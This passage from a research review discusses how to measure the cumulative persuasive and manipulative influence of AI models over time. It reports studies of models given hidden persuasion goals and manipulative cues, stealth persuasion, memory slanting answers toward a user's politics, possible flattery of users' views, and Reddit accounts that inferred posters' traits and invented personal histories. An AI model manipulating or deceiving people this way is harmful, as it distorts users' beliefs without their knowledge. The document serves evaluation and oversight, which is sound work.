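None of the experiments described here surveyed the friends or families of people an AI had persuaded, or checked whether participants who said they would challenge other believers actually did. There is therefore no direct estimate of how much spillover between people adds to the cumulative influence of AI persuasion.

The closest evidence concerns problem-solving. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants could learn a counterintuitive strategy from an AI, and later participants could learn it only from earlier ones. The researchers tested whether the last generation still did better than people whose chain had begun with a human. This design measures what people pass on separately from what they learn from an AI. But a good strategy earns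 a better score, which gives people a reason to copy it that they don't have with political opinions.

An AI's arguments may lose much of their force when people repeat them, because someone retelling the conversation a week later may remember only one or two of its many claims. But the person repeating them may be a partner or close friend, with years of trust to draw on and many chances to return to the subject. The human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were strangers to the people they argued with.

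The voting experiments show that the amount of influence passed between people could vary widely. If an AI moves someone's opinion by 8 points and 60% of the change passes to one other person in the household, that person moves by 4.8 points. Nobody else moves if opinions spread as little as voting did among ordinary Facebook friends.

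## Study designs that could measure cumulative manipulation

A single experiment is unlikely to measure cumulative influence, because controlling one part of it usually keeps researchers from measuring another. If researchers pay people to attend a persuasive chat every month, they know exactly how many chats each person attended but not how often those people would have started one themselves. A set of studies that each estimate one part would be more realistic.

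| Unknown | What researchers would randomise | What they could estimate | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Number of persuasive conversations | Whether the twelfth adds as much as the first | How many conversations people would choose to have |
| Fading | Date on which exposure stops | How much lasts without further exposure | Whether people forgot the arguments or heard better ones |
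| Exposure | Slant of an assistant in ordinary use | Effect at the rate at which the topic really comes up | Effect on topics that people hardly ever raise |
| Spillover | Share of each community that gets the slanted assistant | Change among people who don't have it | Influence that crosses community borders |
| Counter-influence | Which of two rival assistants people have: one, both or neither | Whether opposing effects cancel | How often people hear both sides in real life |

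### Varying the dose and then stopping it

To study accumulation, researchers could randomly assign people to 0, 1, 3, 6 or 12 monthly conversations in which an AI argues for the same policy. Everyone would chat with the AI every month for a year, with neutral conversations in the other months, so that the groups have the same amount of contact with the AI but different amounts of persuasion. The persuasive conversations would come at the end of the year. Otherwise, someone's only persuasive conversation might take place eleven months before the final survey, and researchers couldn't tell whether a smaller effect came from having fewer conversations or from the effect fading over time.

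The table shows the predicted results right after the last conversation for three of the hypothetical patterns from the discussion of repeated conversations, assuming the first conversation adds 10 points.

| Persuasive conversations | 60% of the total fades each month | 40% of each effect is permanent | 40% is permanent, and each conversation closes a fifth of the gap to a 50-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
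| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 18 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 30 | 23.6 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 54 | 34.0 |

The first and last patterns differ by half a point after three conversations, which almost no experiment could detect, and by 17 points after twelve. The studies of repeated conversations described earlier, except for the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, had five sessions or fewer, so they would have had trouble telling these patterns apart even with perfect control groups.

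The trial by Kirk and colleagues also shows why two dose levels are too few. Moderately warm versions of the AI produced the most attachment, a peak that a trial comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed.

Some people assigned to twelve conversations will attend only four. Those who attend all twelve are probably more patient, or more open to the argument, than the average participant. Researchers should therefore compare participants by the number of conversations they were randomly assigned, even though this underestimates the effect of attending all twelve.

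A withdrawal phase would test whether the influence fades once the conversations stop. After six months of persuasive conversations, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to stop while the others continue, then survey both halves and the control group several times over the following months. If the people who stopped return to the control group's average, the influence depended on continued conversations, but this wouldn't explain why they returned. Sending counter-arguments to a random subset of them would show how much faster counter-arguments bring people back, though not how many they encounter on their own.

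### Recording ordinary use

In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the chatbot argued only when users raised the policy. That makes the exposure realistic, but people who often raise a policy probably care more about it, so comparing them with people who rarely do wouldn't isolate the effect of more exposure.

It would help to randomise each answer about the policy, giving it an even chance of being slanted. Of two people who each raise the policy ten times, one might then get three slanted answers and the other seven, purely by chance. Health researchers use a similar method, the micro-randomised trial, to test prompts on people's phones. But a slanted answer might discourage someone from raising the subject again, and people with ten mentions would then no longer be comparable. Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing each user's share of slanted answers in advance and comparing users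 by that share.

*Long-term Measurements* warns that people who know someone is logging their chats may use a chatbot differently. If they avoid politics, researchers will underestimate exposure. Logs are also a poor substitute for surveys, since a user who never mentions an opinion may still have one.

Outside researchers can study some of what users are exposed to without a company's data, as an audit described on the CITP Blog shows. Its participants asked ChatGPT each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Answers to the same question differ somewhat even when no setting changes, so the repetition let the researchers subtract this variation from the difference between answers with memory on and off. They also tested the app that people use, whereas most audits query models through a programming interface, where the answers can be different.

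The audit could show how ChatGPT would answer certain questions, but not whether anyone would have asked them. Researchers need real chat histories to find that out. A growing number of projects let users donate anonymised copies, although donors may not be typical users.

### Whole towns, couples and rival assistants

In a saturation design, researchers randomly assign each town a share of residents who will get the slanted assistant, such as 0%, 10%, 50% or 90%, and then randomly pick those residents. They can compare people without the assistant in a 50% town with people in a 0% town, and any difference is spillover.

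In the worked case of a permanent assistant, spillover grew from 0.2 points when 10% of people used it to 1.8 points when 90% did. With a standard deviation of 25 points, and before allowing for clustering, detecting a 1.8-point shift takes about 3,000 non-users per group, while detecting a 0.2-point shift takes about 245,000. But a town where 90% of people have the assistant has few non-users left to survey.

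Residents also have friends in other towns and read the same national news, so some influence would reach the comparison towns and the study would underestimate spillover.

A cheaper first study could use couples, since the voting experiments found the strongest spillover in close relationships. Researchers could give the assistant to one randomly chosen partner in half of the couples and to nobody in the rest, then survey both partners for months. This would show how much of an AI's influence passes to a partner, and whether the partner pulls the user back toward their earlier views. Researchers would learn little about influence among friends, colleagues or strangers online.

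A trial of counter-influence would need four groups: one with an assistant that favours a policy, one with an assistant that opposes it, one with both and one with neither. If the effects add up, the shift in the group with both equals the sum of the shifts in the two single-assistant groups. Testing for a departure from that sum takes about four times as many participants in total as testing one assistant against none, if the departure is as large as the effect of one assistant.

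Simulations suggest that the effects may not simply add up. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) reports campaigns among AI agents that read each other's posts. The researchers could run the same population with and without each campaign, which is impossible with people. On two false claims, the campaign in favour raised agreement slightly, but only until the campaigning stopped, while the effect of the campaign against them lasted. On nuclear safety, the campaigns for and against both raised acceptance. These results can help researchers choose what to test, but the agents are language models, and simulated users tend to behave less realistically the longer a simulation runs.

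### How many people a small effect requires

Kalla's estimate of 0.034 SD for eight weeks of stealth persuasion gives a sense of how large these studies would have to be. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) ÷ effect²**

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The effect is measured in standard deviations, and R² is the share of variation in the final answers that people's earlier answers explain. Without earlier answers, the study requires about 13,600 people per group. If earlier answers explain three quarters of the variation, it requires about 3,400.

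That assumption is optimistic because it requires a correlation of about 0.87 between first and last answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the number rises to 4,900. Kalla's experiment had about 1,050 people per group, if the groups were equal. Even with a correlation of 0.87, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 SD or more.

Randomising towns instead of individuals raises the number because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. A hundred neighbours who share a local newspaper and a closed factory tell researchers less about the country than a hundred strangers do. Statisticians multiply the sample by a design effect:

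**design effect = 1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × ICC**

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns. With 100 people per town and an ICC of only 0.01, the design effect, which is the factor by which the sample must grow, is about 2, so each group needs 27,000 people in 270 towns instead of 13,600 people. Even with more people surveyed in each town, detecting this effect would still require at least 136 towns per group. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could cut these numbers by three quarters if those answers explain the differences between towns as well as the differences between individuals.

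Dropout further increases the number of people a trial must recruit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, of whom 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. At that rate, a trial that needs 3,400 people per group at the end would have to start with about 9,200 per group. Dropout can be much lower, as in the month-long trial, but Talk2AI lost most of its participants over only four weekly sessions.

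A larger starting sample restores the precision lost to dropout, but it doesn't make the remaining people typical. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero. A persuasion trial should do the same, because people who quit an assistant over its opinions are part of the result.

The companies that run chatbots could reach the necessary scale most easily. Technology companies often release a change to a random share of users and compare them with everyone else. To get 13,600 survey answers per group at a 2% response rate, a company would need about 680,000 users in each group, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions who use the largest chatbots. It could keep one group on an older version for a year and randomise whole regions to measure spillover.

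Such experiments could use features chatbots already have, so nobody would need to build a manipulative one. In the CITP audit, ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards each user's party. If OpenAI switched memory off for a random group of users and months later surveyed them and the users who kept it, the difference in their political views would be the effect of memory in ordinary use. That would include the effect of everything else memory does besides slanting answers, such as making people use the chatbot more.

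### Telling manipulation from other kinds of change

To tell whether an assistant manipulated people, researchers would have to examine how it argued and what people think of the change in their views once they know about it.

Studies could start by checking claims for accuracy, which automated tools can already do for hundreds of thousands of claims. But accuracy checks miss misleading omissions. Over a year, a user might get thirty answers about a tax that each look fair on their own but all leave out the same drawback. Checkers would therefore need to read a user's whole history on a topic and compare it with what a balanced account would include.

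Studies also need to measure changes in belief and behaviour directly, because counting manipulative cues is not enough. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and told it to use specific manipulative cues in some conversations and not to deceive or invent anything in others. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Results also differed between topics and countries, so the findings of a year-long trial on American politics might not apply to health advice in India.

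Researchers can test whether an influence depends on concealment by disclosing it to a random half of the participants. In *Just the facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them weakened its effect on conspiracy beliefs by an estimated average of only about 1.8 points (interval: 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger). Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counter-argument weakened the effect by 7.2 points. The effect therefore seems to have depended much more on the arguments than on concealing the AI's purpose. In Orchinik and Rand's political experiments, however, a warning roughly halved the AI's effect.

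Concealment doesn't always make persuasion stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, perhaps because a chatbot that has to be subtle can't push as hard. Labels and a briefing lowered the share from 61.2% to only 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. An influence that still works after disclosure can be harmful, since an appeal to guilt can work on someone who recognises it.

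Another test is whether people stand by their choices or views after learning how they were influenced. After the bookshop experiment, the researchers told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take cash. A long trial could show participants the slanted answers they had received next to balanced ones, then ask whether they still held their new view, and ask again a month later. The control group should read the same material, because reading it could change opinions by itself.

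This test can fail in both directions. People may defend an opinion only because it has become theirs. They may also overreact, as participants did in the 2026 conspiracy experiments, where belief fell below its starting level after the correction. If people keep a change after they learn everything about it, the change is less likely to be manipulation, but manipulation is still possible.

### Comparing AI with informed deliberation

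None of these tests defines good influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, so that no one has to decide which opinions are right. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers survey the participants before and after.

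Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A randomly chosen three quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had one said it had changed their views.

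Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after a chat with an AI. This held for questions on general politics and on how chatbots should behave. The travel group showed no such relation, so just talking to a chatbot or thinking about the questions again doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated them quite differently on accuracy and enjoyment.

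Deliberation brought people closer together, but the chats did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and hardly changed after the chats (a rise of 0.03). The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although this rise was not statistically distinguishable from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

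This is a promising measure for cumulative influence because researchers could repeat it. If an assistant's users drift over a year in a direction that informed citizens don't take, someone should look into why. The comparison has clear limits, though:

- A chatbot could use false claims to move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll, and it would score well.
- A chatbot with better information than the poll's participants could move people the other way and score badly.
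- Polls go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.
- Organisers have to choose the briefing material and experts, so no deliberative poll is perfectly neutral.

Hewitt and colleagues also advise developers against training models to match the polls. A model could learn to reproduce the results without anything resembling deliberation.

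### Behaviour as an outcome

An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on their actions, so long trials should measure both. Akbulut and colleagues ended each of their studies by asking participants to make two decisions, one about committing to something in principle and one about committing money. In Talk2AI, Carrillo and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity, but it is easier to be generous with imaginary money than with real money.

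Official records are especially useful in a long study because they include people who have stopped answering surveys. Researchers in the United States can match participants to public voting files, as in the Facebook experiments, but they need large samples. If about 60% of people vote, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 38,000 people per group. Voting files also record only whether someone voted, so researchers could use them to detect that an assistant had discouraged people from voting, but not that it had changed whom they voted for.

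### Consent, debriefing and access

The most realistic study of long-term manipulation would also be the hardest to justify, because it would have to keep participants unaware of the persuasion so that they couldn't guard against it. The University of Zurich's experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView shows what can go wrong. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary of the study, reports that AI-powered accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past activity.

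The university's ethics committee approved the study, a team member read every comment before the accounts posted it, and the team planned to tell the community afterwards. These precautions did not give the posters a choice about taking part or stop the accounts from inventing personal histories.

Secrecy made the conversations realistic, but the results are inconclusive. Posters publicly credited 17–18% of comments from the two most successful versions of the AI with changing their view, compared with 3% of human comments. The researchers randomised only between versions of the AI, and took the human figure from the forum's ordinary comments. They also discarded posts that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people deleted posts more often after an irritating reply, the AI's reported success rate is too high. The study couldn't measure cumulative influence, because it recorded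 reactions to individual comments and not what anyone believed months later.

Participants could instead agree at the start that an assistant may sometimes argue for a position over the coming months, without learning when or on what. This would probably make some of them more cautious, so the study would tend to underestimate the effect on unsuspecting users. *Long-term Measurements* recommends dynamic consent, which lets people change what they share as a study goes on. This matters more in a year-long study than in a nine-minute one, because participants can't know at the start what they will tell a chatbot months later.

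Akbulut and colleagues study minor harms as a sign of larger ones because, they argue, researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment. They debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. In a study of how long persuasion lasts, researchers can't fully debrief participants when the persuasion stops and still measure how its effect fades. But if they wait six months, people live with opinions that the experiment gave them, and may vote based on those opinions.

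Spillover makes the ethical problem worse, because a participant's partner or friends never agreed to take part and may never hear the debriefing. Studies of whole communities should therefore avoid deliberate deception and use only low-stakes topics or accurate arguments. Researchers could also give randomly chosen participants a more balanced assistant than the one they already use. Nobody would be exposed to more slant than usual, and comparing the two groups would still show the effect of the usual slant.

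*Long-term Measurements* points out that most long-term records of real chats belong to AI companies. Outsiders can therefore often study ordinary use only with a company's help. A company that runs its own trial can choose which questions to ask and whether to publish the answers. Registering the analysis in advance and giving independent researchers the results for every group would reduce this problem. Privacy techniques could also help, such as keeping chats on users' devices and sending researchers only summaries with random noise added.

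### What regulators and developers ask for

Regulators and developers increasingly describe manipulation as a large-scale risk, but their definitions don't specify how long or how widely to measure it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations, but it doesn't set a period of exposure or call for a trial in whole communities.

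Akbulut and colleagues note that both documents define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. An ethical experiment can't produce significant harm, so developers can either show that a model changes minor decisions in a laboratory or look for harm after release, when its cause is much harder to establish.

Google DeepMind added a harmful-manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, over the course of people's interactions with the model. That wording could cover repeated use. However, the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro are based on the methods of Akbulut and colleagues, which measure the effect of a single session with at least five exchanges. The test could therefore miss a model whose influence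 is weak in one session but builds up over many.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Investigators can catch a network of fake accounts, but they are unlikely to notice a shift of half a point in the average user's opinion.

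The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence but doesn't require tests. It describes real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not widespread. That is a reasonable summary of the known cases, but weaker evidence about slow, slight influence, which nobody would find without a control group.
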